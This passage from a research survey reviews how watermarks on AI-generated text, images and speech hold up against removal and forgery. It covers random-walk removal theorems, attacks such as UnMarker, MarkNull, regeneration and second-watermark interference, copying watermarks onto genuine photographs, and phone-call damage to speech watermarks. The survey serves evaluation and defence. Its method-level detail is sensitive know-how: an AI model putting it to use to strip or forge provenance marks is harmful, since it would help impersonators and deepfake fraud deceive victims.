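The attacker can make ε₂ as small as they like by taking more steps. A low false positive rate therefore makes removal more certain, even though it also makes a detector trustworthy.

The simplest version of the theorem covers only starting answers of at least median quality, so it guarantees only about half this success rate, or 45% for a detector with a 10% false positive rate. A stronger version of the second assumption brings the guarantee close to the full rate. Neither version of the theorem specifies how many steps a real text or picture would need.

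The final answer has to be as good as the first, but it doesn't have to mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a student who would be happy with any essay that earned the same grade. Many impersonators have similar freedom. The fraudster who wrote to Fideuram's chairman needed a convincing request for help, which could have been worded in many ways. For a fake photograph of a minister, the quality score would also have to measure whether the face still looked like the minister's.

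Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one, so an attacker could ask the watermarked model itself to grade the results. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but then the model can't embed a watermark either.

They also tried the attack on news-style passages from the language model Llama 2, using a much weaker model to suggest replacements for short stretches of text. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, far below the usual threshold of 4. GPT-4, acting as an independent judge, only slightly preferred the original passages. A version of the attack for images worked against Stable Signature.

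### How well the walk works in practice

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text. It used the green-list watermark and two others, SIR and Adaptive, which take account of the meaning of the preceding words. Its seven editing methods ranged from replacing single words to rewriting whole documents, with up to 1,000 steps.

To test whether the walks had mixed, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 identified the source in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the rest.

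The walks therefore fell well short of mixing, but text that keeps traces of the original can still lose its watermark. For example, an edited story can keep its plot but lose the pattern of word choices that the detector tests for. Mixing guarantees removal, but an attacker can succeed without it.

The quality judges were also unreliable. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human opinions on 795 edited texts and compared them with automated judges' verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o with extra training, scored 77% on a measure that penalises both approving bad edits and rejecting good ones. It was too expensive for long attacks, so the walks used a judge that scored 70%.

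On average, the walks removed the watermark 26% of the time. Human reviewers thought about 60% of the successful results they checked were worse than the originals, which reduced the success rate to about 10%. These averages include editing methods that hardly ever worked, and a sensible attacker would choose a better one. After human review, the best method succeeded 18% of the time against Adaptive, 23% against the green-list watermark and 49% against SIR. Attackers with access to the detector could have stopped when the watermark was faintest, which would have raised the average before human review from 26% to 36%.

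Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can connect all good answers. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably produce incoherent stories along the way, which the quality judge would reject. An attacker could get around this by accepting a temporary loss of quality or making larger edits.

The theorem is conditional, so these experiments don't refute it, but they show that its assumptions were far from true for the models and numbers of steps tested. It was therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker could remove a text watermark at the time. The results are less reassuring now, because language models have become better at rewriting and judging text. Stronger open models also make removal less necessary, since, as both teams point out, an attacker whose own model was as good as the watermarked one could use it to write a new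 answer.

Many attacks don't use a random walk. Paraphrasing weakens text watermarks, and regeneration can remove image watermarks in a single pass. But Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, found that removal leaves its own traces. They trained a separate program to recognise the results of each of six attacks on image watermarks, including the random walk. With a target false positive rate of 1%, every program detected at least 99% of the altered images. In a separate check of 750 images from five of the attacks, only one had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and gone undetected.

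An investigator could use such programs to show that someone had tampered with a picture. But each program was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, so it might miss a new one. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised conditions, an attacker can remove a watermark without leaving traces.

### What cryptographic watermarks guarantee

Cryptographers have proved more encouraging results by asking for less than a strong watermark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, designed a text watermark with three guarantees:

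- **Undetectability:** Without the key, no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if the tester chooses many prompts and adapts them to earlier answers.
- **Completeness:** With the key, the detector finds the watermark in any answer that involved enough random choices.
- **Soundness:** The detector has a negligible chance of flagging text that someone wrote independently of the key.

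The model begins each answer with ordinary random choices. Once these choices contain a set number of random bits, the software combines the opening words with the secret key to calculate the numbers that select the remaining words. Openings this random almost never repeat, so the numbers look new each time, and the same prompt can produce different answers, unlike with the Gumbel method. The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tests every possible endpoint.

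Undetectability ensures that users can't notice any loss of quality, and that outsiders can't learn the watermark's pattern just by collecting answers. But it also rules out watermarks in very short messages. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks answers containing only t bits of randomness, an outsider can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t, which is manageable when t is small. If the opening needs 128 random bits, a common security level in cryptography, and each token supplies two, the opening alone would take 64 tokens, three times the length of the message to Fideuram's chairman.

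An undetectable watermark can still be removed. A single word has too little randomness to carry one, so a text assembled from one-word answers has no watermark. Christ and colleagues proved that this method defeats every undetectable watermark if users can specify how the model's answer begins. They estimated that producing an 8,000-token text this way would cost $960 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, about 2,000 times the normal cost.

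Ordinary editing also damaged the original scheme, because its detector needs an unbroken stretch of text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, addressed this with a code that looks random to anyone without the key but remains readable after some of its symbols change. They used it to build the first undetectable text watermark that could survive random replacements and deletions affecting a constant fraction of the text. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* applies the same idea to the starting noise of a diffusion model.

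Real attackers choose their edits deliberately. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues proved in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) that Christ and Gunn's codes also withstand errors chosen by someone who has seen earlier coded messages. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), Christ, Golowich and colleagues built codes that survive any edits an attacker chooses, up to a certain number. The claim that these newer codes look random depends on an unproven conjecture.

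### How much damage a watermark can survive

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found the exact limit for watermarks of this kind when an attacker changes each symbol independently. If the code uses q different symbols, no detector can be reliable once the attacker can change more than a share

1 − 1/q

of them. For a code made of zeros and ones, the limit is half.

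The proof starts with an attacker who replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. About half the bits will stay the same by chance, but the new string is random and contains no information about the old one. A detector that flagged it would also have to flag random strings that never had a watermark. Tolerating more false positives doesn't help, because a detector that flagged half of all random strings would still miss about half of the damaged watermarks.

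If an attacker flips fewer than half of a watermark's bits, detection is still possible if the code is long enough. Suppose a detector compares 16,384 bits from a picture with the bits it expects. An unwatermarked picture matches 8,192 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 64. If an attacker flips 45% of the watermark's bits, about 9,011 still match, which is almost 13 standard deviations above that average. At 49%, the difference shrinks to about 2.6 standard deviations, and at 50% it disappears.

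The limit applies to the hidden bits, which can change a lot even when the picture barely changes. Francati and colleagues found that slightly reframing the picture flipped almost half the bits of the undetectable image watermark and defeated its decoder in every one of more than 1,000 trials. The attack required no access to the key or the detector. But the theorem assumes that bits are flipped independently, which reframing doesn't do, so a detector that first realigned the picture might still recover the watermark.

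### Resisting removal and resisting forgery

Text watermarks have the same weakness as soft binding, because a watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning. Suppose a ministry uses a watermarked model to write a 300-word notice containing the sentence "We will never ask you to transfer your savings." A forger who deletes "never" changes one word in 300, and any reasonably robust watermark will survive.

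How much this matters depends on what people think the watermark proves. The ministry's model still wrote almost all of the altered notice, so a label saying "AI-generated" would be accurate. But the watermark would help the forger if readers took it as proof that the ministry had approved the message. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) warns that forged watermarks could also damage an AI provider's reputation and expose it to legal liability.

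Soundness offers no protection here, because it covers only people whose writing is independent of the key, and the forger started with watermarked text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) therefore proposes a stronger guarantee. Given a rule for when two texts count as close, the detector should accept a text if it is close to something the model wrote, and reject it if it isn't. Accepting close texts prevents removal of the watermark by small edits, and rejecting all others prevents forgery of substantially new content. The scheme can't ban every change, as an ordinary digital signature does, because then correcting a typo would invalidate the watermark.

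Lin and colleagues built the first undetectable scheme that meets both requirements, but only for edits that replace symbols without adding or deleting any. A one-word replacement that reversed the meaning of the ministry's notice would still pass. To address this, they let the detector recover the part of the original text that the forger copied, so a reader could compare the two versions and see what had changed.

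Digital signatures, unlike watermarks, are hard to forge but easy to delete. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the advantages of both in an image watermark that survives ordinary editing, that nobody can forge, and that anyone can check without a secret key. Signed metadata lacks only the first of these properties, while existing watermarks have only the first.

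Their design uses an embedding, a numerical fingerprint of the picture that should change little under ordinary editing. The publisher signs the embedding, then hides it and the signature in the picture as a watermark. A verifier reads the watermark, confirms the signature, and compares the signed embedding with a new one calculated from the picture. If a forger has replaced the minister's face, the two embeddings should not match.

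Fairoze and colleagues prove that this works if each component does, but it can't yet be built securely. Attackers can alter a picture so that today's embedding models give it nearly the same numbers as a completely different one, which would make the publisher's signature appear valid for the wrong picture. Better embedding models were somewhat harder to fool, which gives some hope for future versions. Space is another obstacle, because a common type of digital signature takes up 512 bits, almost four times the payload of the SynthID version for outside partners, and the embedding needs room as well. Even a working version would be guaranteed to survive only accidental damage, so an impersonator could still try to remove the mark.

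## Laboratory tests of image watermarks: removal and forgery

Proofs show that attackers can remove watermarks in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how often they succeed, how long removal takes and how much it degrades the image. Developers mostly test their watermarks against ordinary editing, while security researchers test them against deliberate attacks. The same watermark can therefore score above 99% in one paper and far lower in another, and both results can be correct.

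### SynthID and everyday edits

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard computer vision dataset. They resized the photographs to 512 by 512 pixels, gave each a 136-bit payload and applied 30 common edits, such as crops, filters and compression. They did the same with seven openly available watermarks. In one round they chose the strength of each edit at random, and in another they set each edit to the strongest level in its range.

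At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found Google's SynthID-O in 99.98% of photographs edited at random strengths and an average of 99.72% of those edited at full strength. The next best watermark, Meta's WAM, was detected in 90.62% and 83.37%. The gap was wider for combinations of edits, where the detection rates were 98.06% for SynthID-O and 55.96% for WAM. On noisy images, WAM and StegaStamp were both detected 100% of the time, fractionally more often than SynthID-O.

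SynthID-O kept its lead when the team repeated the test at each watermark's preferred image size. This removed a possible advantage for SynthID-O, since most of its rivals work at 256 by 256 pixels. It again scored 99.72% at full strength, and no rival reached 80%. It also carried a longer payload than all but one of the others, and human raters found fewer visible flaws in its images. StegaStamp was robust partly because it was the easiest watermark to see. However, Google chose the edits and ran the other watermarks with their published default settings. Two of those watermarks were versions of VideoSeal, which Meta designed mainly for video.

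The "full strength" edits are milder than the worst an attacker could do. The team chose edits that anyone can make on a phone, limited their strength so that people could still recognise the content, and did not adjust them to defeat a particular watermark. The benchmark leaves out regeneration and forgery, which Gowal and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper. It also leaves out adversarial examples, in which the attacker calculates small changes that make the decoder give a wrong answer, and surrogate models, in which the attacker calculates those changes using a substitute for the decoder.

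Google tested SynthID against attacks internally and ensured it resisted some weak forms of regeneration, but published no success rates for these attacks. The 99.72% figure is good evidence that SynthID-O survives ordinary editing, but weak evidence of how well it resists a skilled attacker.

### Why redrawing removes signals that survive compression

JPEG compression keeps a rough copy of the original pixels. It adds errors, but these have little to do with the watermark, so a decoder can average them out over the whole picture. Suppose a watermark makes half the pixels in a 512-by-512 image one level brighter and the other half one level darker, in a secret arrangement. A simple detector measures how well a picture matches that arrangement. If it can ignore the picture's own content, the average score is

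z = a√N / σ

standard deviations above chance. Here N is the number of pixels (262,144), a is the share of the pattern that survives, and σ is the typical size of the random errors.

Even with random errors of 10 levels, ten times the strength of the watermark, the score is 51 if the whole pattern survives and 10 if a fifth of it does. If only 1% survives, the score drops to 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. An attacker therefore gains little by adding random errors and much more by removing the pattern.

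Regeneration removes a watermark by reducing the picture to a compact description and generating new pixels from it. The model draws skin, hair and cloth much as they looked in its training pictures. A watermark made of faint variations in pixel brightness adds almost nothing to the description, so most of it disappears. This is a problem for designers because the less a watermark affects what a picture shows, the more easily a generative model can redraw the picture without it.

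In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) made 100 images with each of nine watermarks and compared the effects of ordinary edits, earlier attacks and a new attack of their own. The table gives the share of payload bits that the decoder still read correctly for four of the watermarks. Guessing would get about 50% right. The autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it.

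| Watermark | Where the signal is added | After JPEG compression | After redrawing by an autoencoder | After redrawing by a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | Finished picture | 98.62% | 64.78% | 61.75% |
| Stable Signature | Generator's image decoder | 79.77% | 62.66% | 48.80% |
| SleeperMark | Network that removes the noise | 99.75% | 95.98% | 99.81% |
| Gaussian Shading | Starting noise | 99.93% | 98.59% | 99.74% |

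RivaGAN survived compression almost perfectly but lost most of its signal when a model redrew the picture. Gaussian Shading survived both, because its signal influences the layout of the scene, which redrawing mostly preserves. To damage Gaussian Shading, an attacker has to change the picture's structure or interfere with the starting noise that the detector recovers from it. One earlier attack, which turns the picture into something like the next frame of a film, reduced Gaussian Shading to 50.60%. However, it produced by far the worst image quality of the attacks compared, and it can move objects out of place.

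An attacker may not need specialised software to remove a watermark. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used general-purpose image models to redraw pictures with Tree-Ring watermarks. The detector still found the watermark in 56% of the pictures redrawn by a commercial model, so people with little technical skill can remove watermarks this way, but not reliably. Redrawing may also replace one sign of AI with another, since a commercial service can add its own watermark or signed metadata to the pictures it returns.

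### UnMarker

The best-known removal attack, *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025), assumes that the attacker has only the watermarked picture. The attacker can't query the detector, doesn't know which watermark the company uses, and has no unwatermarked pictures from the same generator.

The attack relies on an argument about where a robust watermark can be. A detector has to work on any picture, so the watermark must be in a property that the detector can measure in all of them. Individual pixel values vary too much between pictures, and cropping may remove changes confined to one area. A picture is also a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole scene to rapid ones at the edges of objects, but the positions of these waves (their phases) depend heavily on what the picture shows. Kassis and Hengartner therefore conclude that a robust watermark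 must alter the overall strength of the waves at different frequencies. An attacker who disturbs those strengths can damage a watermark without knowing its design.

UnMarker, an attack that tries to remove watermarks, uses a different method for each of two groups. Watermarks that leave an image's content unchanged mainly alter its fine detail, and small changes are enough to remove them. "Semantic" watermarks, which can influence the content itself, mainly alter the broad structure and texture, so removing them takes larger changes. For both groups, UnMarker uses an automatic measure of visual similarity to keep its changes to places where people are unlikely to notice them.

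Kassis and Hengartner tested a removal attack on seven watermarks, including Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp. After the attack and some light cropping, no watermark was detected in more than 43% of images. They conclude that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes.

United Nations University's *UnMarker, the AI Tool That Exposes the Fatal Flaw in Deepfake Defense* wrongly calls any detection rate below 50% no better than chance. A coin toss would also flag half of all unwatermarked pictures, whereas a useful detector flags very few of them. If a detector had a false positive rate of 1% and still found 43% of attacked pictures, a positive result would be 43 times as likely for a watermarked picture as for an unwatermarked one, so it would remain strong evidence. The attack mainly makes a negative result less useful, because more than half of the watermarked fakes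 would pass.

The same article reports that detection of SynthID fell from 100% to around 21%, a figure Kassis had given to the technology site The Register. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* states only that the method worked more than half the time on systems including SynthID and Stable Signature. Neither account quotes a reply from Google. The university also announced that the tool can remove any AI image watermark, but a success rate of "more than 50 per cent" does not support that claim.

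Cao and colleagues had mixed results when they ran UnMarker with the original paper's settings. It reduced detection of Tree-Ring to 46%, close to the published figure, but the decoder still read 93.41% of Stable Signature's bits correctly. That would be about 45 of the watermark's 48 bits, above the 41 that its designers require for a false positive rate of one in a million. Gaussian Shading kept 99.48% of its bits. This may be a counterexample to the argument by elimination, because Gaussian Shading stores its payload in the signs of the starting numbers and does not depend on unusual wave strengths.

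Cropping may explain some of the differences. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reports that one version of UnMarker without cropping left about 96% of Tree-Ring watermarks detectable. When UnMarker also cropped the pictures by 10%, its best result left 18% detectable. Tree-Ring is sensitive to the position of its pattern, so cropping can cause much of this drop. For Stable Signature, however, the watermark's designers found that cropping made little difference, and the conflict between the two sets of results remains unexplained.

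The attack could work better if attackers can query a detector. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that companies would keep their detectors private, but people can now ask Google's Gemini app to check a picture for SynthID. An attacker can therefore see whether an attempt has failed and try again. If each attempt had an independent 79% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time.

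### MarkNull

Cao and colleagues designed MarkNull to work on watermarks in the starting noise as well as those in the pixels. The attacker has no access to the detector, but uses a public image generator as a stand-in for the one that made the picture. A finished picture remains statistically related to the noise it came from, and detectors for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading depend on this relationship to recover the watermark. MarkNull changes the picture just enough to weaken the relationship. For watermarks in the pixels, the attack works more like regeneration, keeping what fits the image patterns the model has learned and discarding the rest.

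Across eight watermarks with payloads, MarkNull reduced the average share of correctly read bits from 99.81% to 53.14%. It also reduced detection of Tree-Ring, which has no payload, from 100% to 43% at a false positive rate of 1%. The test used only 100 pictures per watermark, so the 43% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and is not clearly better than UnMarker's 46%.

The average of 53.14% makes removal look more complete than it was, because results above and below 50% partly cancel out. The eight results differed from chance by about seven points on average, rather than the three points that 53.14% suggests. For VINE, a watermark designed to survive AI editing, the decoder still read 64.93% of the bits correctly. If VINE's payload had 100 bits, an unwatermarked picture would match it in 65 or more places only about once in 570 tries. A detector could therefore still find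 the watermark in many of the attacked pictures, even though nobody could read the payload reliably.

Bit accuracy well below 50% can also be misleading. In video tests by Cao and colleagues, an earlier attack left only 17% of the bits correct for a watermark called VideoMark. They explain that the defender could flip all the bits and recover about 83% of the payload. MarkNull avoided this by bringing VideoMark to 50.30%, but its result for Gaussian Shading images was 41.55%, which suggests that some of the signal survived there in inverted form.

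The attacker had an advantage in the experiment because the stand-in was an older version of the Stable Diffusion model that produced most of the watermarked pictures. The mathematical argument that the attack transfers between generators also assumes that both represent pictures in the same way. An attacker may not have such a close match for a company's private model.

That limitation did not protect SynthID, whose watermark is in the finished picture. Cao and colleagues attacked 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and asked Gemini to look for the watermark after each attack. Gemini still found it in all 20 after an autoencoder had redrawn them, which is consistent with Google's statement that it trained SynthID to resist weak regeneration. It found the watermark in none of them after any of the other eight attacks, which included UnMarker, MarkNull and redrawing by a diffusion model.

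Twenty pictures are a small sample, but if an attack's true success rate were below 86%, the chance of 20 successes out of 20 would be less than 5%. The autoencoder result shows that Gemini did not fail on every altered picture. The test is therefore good evidence that outsiders could defeat the version of SynthID deployed at the time. It doesn't contradict Google's benchmark, which used a different version and no deliberate attacks. Cao and colleagues said they would report the problem to Google's security team.

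Processing time also matters, because Google's stated aim is to make attacks by outsiders too expensive at scale. On the same kind of graphics processor, Cao and colleagues needed more than 700 seconds per picture for UnMarker, although Kassis gave a maximum of two minutes. A faster version of MarkNull took half a second. At 700 seconds per picture, one processor could treat about five pictures an hour with UnMarker, compared with about 7,200 with MarkNull. That difference is important to someone flooding a social network with fakes, but even UnMarker is fast enough for someone impersonating a minister with a single portrait.

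The attacks alter the picture. MarkNull had the best average score for image quality among the methods compared, but the score combines automatic measures, without human ratings. A milder version that still removed SynthID from all 20 pictures changed a typical pixel by about 14 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratio. A viewer without the original might not notice. But Gowal and colleagues found that automatic scores corresponded poorly to what people saw, and an average over a whole picture can hide changes around the eyes or mouth. Neither UnMarker's nor MarkNull's quality measures test whether a colleague would still recognise the minister.

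### Traces of removal

An attack that removes a watermark can leave other evidence behind. Cao and colleagues built a check for their own attack, MarkNull. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a suspect picture, then measures how much the reconstruction differs from that picture. The difference tended to be larger for pictures altered by MarkNull, because the model smoothed away some of the attack's unnatural changes. The check caught more than 90% of attacked pictures with SleeperMark watermarks, with few false alarms. The faster version of MarkNull was harder to catch consistently, because the scores for its pictures overlapped more with those for untouched ones.

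Goonatilake and Ateniese's programs, each trained on one attack, had higher detection rates. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker has to avoid detection of both the watermark and the attempt to remove it.

Checking for traces of an attack is less useful for a suspicious picture that arrives by WhatsApp. Cao and colleagues compared attacked pictures only with clean watermarked ones, but most pictures in circulation have been compressed, resized or altered by a phone's enhancement software. If such processing also makes a picture harder to reconstruct, the check could flag many honest photographs. Even a correct result would show only that someone had processed the picture suspiciously, not that an AI service generated it, because a person can run the same attack on a genuine photograph.

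### Adding a second watermark

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) describes an attack that removes a watermark by adding a second one that disrupts it. This probably works because designers want every watermark to be invisible and to survive compression, which leaves few good places to put one. If two systems use the same places, the second watermark can overwrite the signal that the first system's decoder reads.

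Some pairs of watermarks interfere more than others, so the attacker first has to know which watermark a picture carries. The researchers found that a small classifier could identify the watermarking system from the picture, without the system's detector or secret key. If the classifier wrongly identifies a watermark in an unmarked picture, the attack only slightly lowers the picture's quality.

The classifier's success shows a weakness in claims that outsiders can't detect image watermarks. For most systems, these claims mean that people can't see the watermark, or that a few statistical tests failed to find it. No cryptographic proof backs them, and a trained network may find patterns that simpler tests miss.

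Honest users could run into the same interference. Supporters of signed metadata have proposed using an open watermark, which points to the right database, as well as a company's own private watermark. If the two use the same parts of the picture, whichever is added second could make the first harder to read, so companies would need to test them together. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) tries to defend against UnMarker by combining two watermarks, one in the broad structure of the picture and one in the fine detail, so that an attacker has to disturb both.

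### The claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID

In April 2026 a developer who uses the name Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out SynthID's pattern without inside access. The weakness was in pictures with almost no content. Anything visible in a generated image that should be completely black must come from the watermark or from small errors, so comparing many such images makes the watermark easier to isolate. "Every nonzero pixel is literally just the watermark," the developer wrote, according to techyes' *Google SynthID AI watermarking system reverse engineered*.

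Google denied the claim. The article shows one picture before and after treatment, with only slight visible differences, and says the tool partially removed the watermark, enough to fool detectors. The developer also said the tool confuses the decoder rather than deleting the watermark. The reporter did not test the tool, and one pair of pictures can't show how often it works.

The claim is partly plausible. Gowal and colleagues had already identified nearly uniform images as a difficult case, and suggested that a company could choose not to watermark them. That would deny attackers these unusually revealing examples, but would leave a few mostly blank pictures unmarked. However, the pattern in a black image may be a poor guide to how the encoder would mark a portrait, because Google trains SynthID to vary its pattern with the content.

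The table compares the removal studies, with Google's benchmark of ordinary editing for reference.

| Study | What the attacker needs | Image quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Ordinary editing software; no deliberate attack | Content stays recognisable | Detector finds 99.72% of SynthID-O watermarks after edits at full strength |
| Kassis and Hengartner | The watermarked picture | Visually similar by an automatic measure | Best detection rate among seven watermarks falls to 43%; Kassis separately reported about 21% for SynthID |
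| Cao and colleagues | The picture and a public image generator | Best average automatic score of the attacks compared; no human ratings | Correctly read bits fall to 53.14% on average; SynthID removed from all 20 pictures |
| *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* | The picture and a general-purpose image model | Little visible distortion, but larger changes than with UnMarker | Detector still finds 56% of Tree-Ring watermarks |
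| *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* | The picture, a small classifier and other watermark encoders | Slight loss from the added watermark | The second watermark disrupts the first |
| Aloshdenny's claim, reported by techyes | Many nearly blank pictures from the generator | Slight differences in one published example | Claimed partial removal; Google denies it |

### Making a genuine photograph look AI-made

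Anyone can forge a watermark without attacking it if its encoder is public. Gowal and colleagues downloaded all seven of the rival watermarks in their benchmark from open repositories, and anyone else can do the same and mark a genuine photograph. A positive result for such a watermark shows only that somebody ran the encoder. The payload can offer some protection if its owner derives it from a private key, but a forger may be able to copy a valid payload from an existing picture. An attacker can also re-watermark a picture with a second company's watermark, which removes the first company's mark and makes the picture appear to come from the second.

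Keeping the encoder private does not always help. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* showed that an attacker could transfer a Tree-Ring or Gaussian Shading watermark to a real photograph, using one watermarked picture and an unrelated public model. Like MarkNull, this attack works because an outsider with a different generator can estimate the starting noise well enough to manipulate it. An attacker can forge the watermark by moving a photograph's estimated noise towards that of a watermarked picture, or remove it by moving the noise away. When Cao and colleagues tested removal, detection of Tree-Ring fell to 34%.

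A forged watermark doesn't have to be perfect, because the detector tolerates damage. Suppose the detector checks for a known 256-bit payload, with a false positive rate of about one in a million. If the bits read from unwatermarked pictures behave like coin tosses, it will flag any picture that matches at least roughly 167 bits, so a forger needs to get only about 65% of them right. The company could require more matches, but it would then fail to detect more of its own pictures after heavy editing.

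Tying the watermark to the content, as Google does with SynthID, should make it harder to copy the watermark onto another image. But Google has not published how often copied watermarks fail, so the evidence for this defence is a description of the design. The evidence that SynthID resists everyday edits, by contrast, comes from tests on 10,000 photographs.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* proposes that the service mark each output with one of several secret keys, chosen at random, and accept a watermark only if exactly one key detects it. A forger who learns the pattern by combining many outputs will tend to produce a mixture that several keys detect. The rule offers less protection against a forger who copies from a single picture, because that picture contains only one key's watermark.

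Also checking for a stored fingerprint, as Google suggests, would help in both cases, because a genuine photograph should not match anything the service generated. But Gowal and colleagues expect companies to delete fingerprints after a set time to limit costs and accidental matches. An old AI-generated picture would then carry a valid watermark but match nothing in the database, just like a forgery. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know when the service made the picture, which may be one of the facts in dispute.

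None of these checks covers a genuine photograph that an AI service has edited. If someone uploads a real picture of the minister, asks for a trivial change and gets back a watermarked file, the watermark is authentic and the fingerprint will match. The result can mislead people in the same way as a forgery, even though the service did produce the file. For a check to catch this, the service would have to record in the payload or the signed metadata whether it generated the whole picture or changed only a small part of it.

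## Laboratory tests of speech and text watermarks

A cloned voice may reach its victim through a phone call, which degrades the sound. A speech watermark therefore has to survive the call as well as any attempt to remove it, whereas most image watermarks only have to survive changes to a file.

### What a phone call does to a watermark

Traditional phone calls carry 8,000 samples of sound per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz. AudioSeal, Meta's speech watermark, works at 16,000 samples per second, so a call removes the upper half of the frequency range it can use.

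A speech codec then compresses the sound by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. Designers often hide watermarks in that same detail, so compression can damage them. *New security and control protocol for VoIP* describes an early design for internet calls whose watermark, at a compression ratio of 53 to 1, was robust only when it carried about one bit per second. At that rate, AudioSeal's 16-bit payload would take about 16 seconds to send.

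The network sends the compressed speech in small packets, some of which arrive late or not at all. The receiving phone fills the gaps with an estimate of the missing sound, which does not contain the watermark. Gaps and delays can also shift the rest of the speech in time, which is a problem for detectors such as WavMark's that have to find the start of each one-second block.

Loudspeakers and microphones add echo and background noise. This happens if a fraudster plays a clone aloud into a handset, or if the victim puts the call on speaker and records it with another device. A fraudster who feeds the clone directly into a calling app doesn't need to play it aloud, which avoids the echo and noise at that end of the call.

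In *CallShield*, Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) argue that AudioSeal and three other watermarks are unsuitable for live calls. All four need about a second or more of sound at a time and more than 8,000 samples per second, but a delay of more than 200 milliseconds disrupts conversation. The delay matters less for catching clones, because a cloning service can mark a whole clip before the fraudster places the call, and a warning that reaches the victim two seconds late is still useful. The low sampling rate of phone calls is harder to avoid.

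### Everyday distortion

The broadest comparison is *SoK*, a 2025 survey of audio watermarks (not the 2024 survey with the same short title). It tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion and attack, using more than 200,000 recordings, and found that none survived every kind.

Some watermarks did well against ordinary processing, however. AudioSeal and Timbre often kept more than 80% of their payload bits correct after noise, MP3 compression and resampling, compared with about 50% for guessing. Both also withstood a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies much as a phone line does. Many of the other watermarks fell below 60% in that test because they relied on high frequencies.

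In *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking*, Özer, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested accidental damage separately from deliberate attacks, using a combination of background noise, resampling and compression common on the web. The bit error rate rose from zero on clean speech to between 3% and 5% for AudioSeal, Timbre and a third watermark, WMCodec. It was 22% for VoiceMark, which was designed to survive voice cloning.

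Tests give contradictory results on whether speech watermarks survive Opus, a codec that many internet calls use. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark, found that Opus could remove watermarks while the speech still sounded good. But *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) reports that AudioSeal and WavMark were detected in every clip after Opus compression at 32 and 64 kilobits per second. *StreamMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for headsets and online meetings, reports more than 99.89% accuracy after Opus.

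Different thresholds may explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues set each detector's threshold on undistorted speech and kept it there. Juvela measured detection at a 1% false positive rate for each distortion separately, which in effect adjusts the threshold to each distortion. That adjustment would not be possible on a victim's phone, where the type of distortion would not be known in advance. Liu and colleagues also tested Opus at bitrates as low as 16 kilobits per second, where it discards more of the audio information.

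Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for routine use on calls, because ten million genuine calls would produce 100,000 false warnings.

Re-recording damaged watermarks more than most digital processing did. *SoK* tested watermarked sound played through a loudspeaker and recorded from half a metre, 2.5 metres and 5 metres. Even at half a metre, the bits recovered from most watermarks were almost random, with WavMark and Timbre the clearest exceptions. At 5 metres none was reliable. With only five recordings per watermark, the test can reveal a large failure but not a precise success rate. In Juvela's larger test, which simulated a room's echo by computer, the detectors still found AudioSeal in 82% of clips and WavMark in all of them. But simulated echo is milder than playback through a real loudspeaker in a real room, and detecting a watermark is easier than reading its payload.

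Watermarks may also protect some people better than others. Liu and colleagues built a balanced set of 20,000 five-second clips in 25 languages. After they added random noise, detectors missed watermarks in women's voices more often than in men's, and the difference was statistically significant for AudioSeal. Miss rates also varied by language and were lower in Georgian, for example. They found no consistent difference by age.

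### Neural codecs

A neural codec reduces speech to a short code and uses a neural network to rebuild the sound. The rebuilt sound can lack the watermark, as in the regeneration attacks on images. Özer and colleagues class neural codecs as a form of transmission because they can make calls and streaming cheaper, while Juvela treats them as attacks because they are free, fast and easy to obtain.

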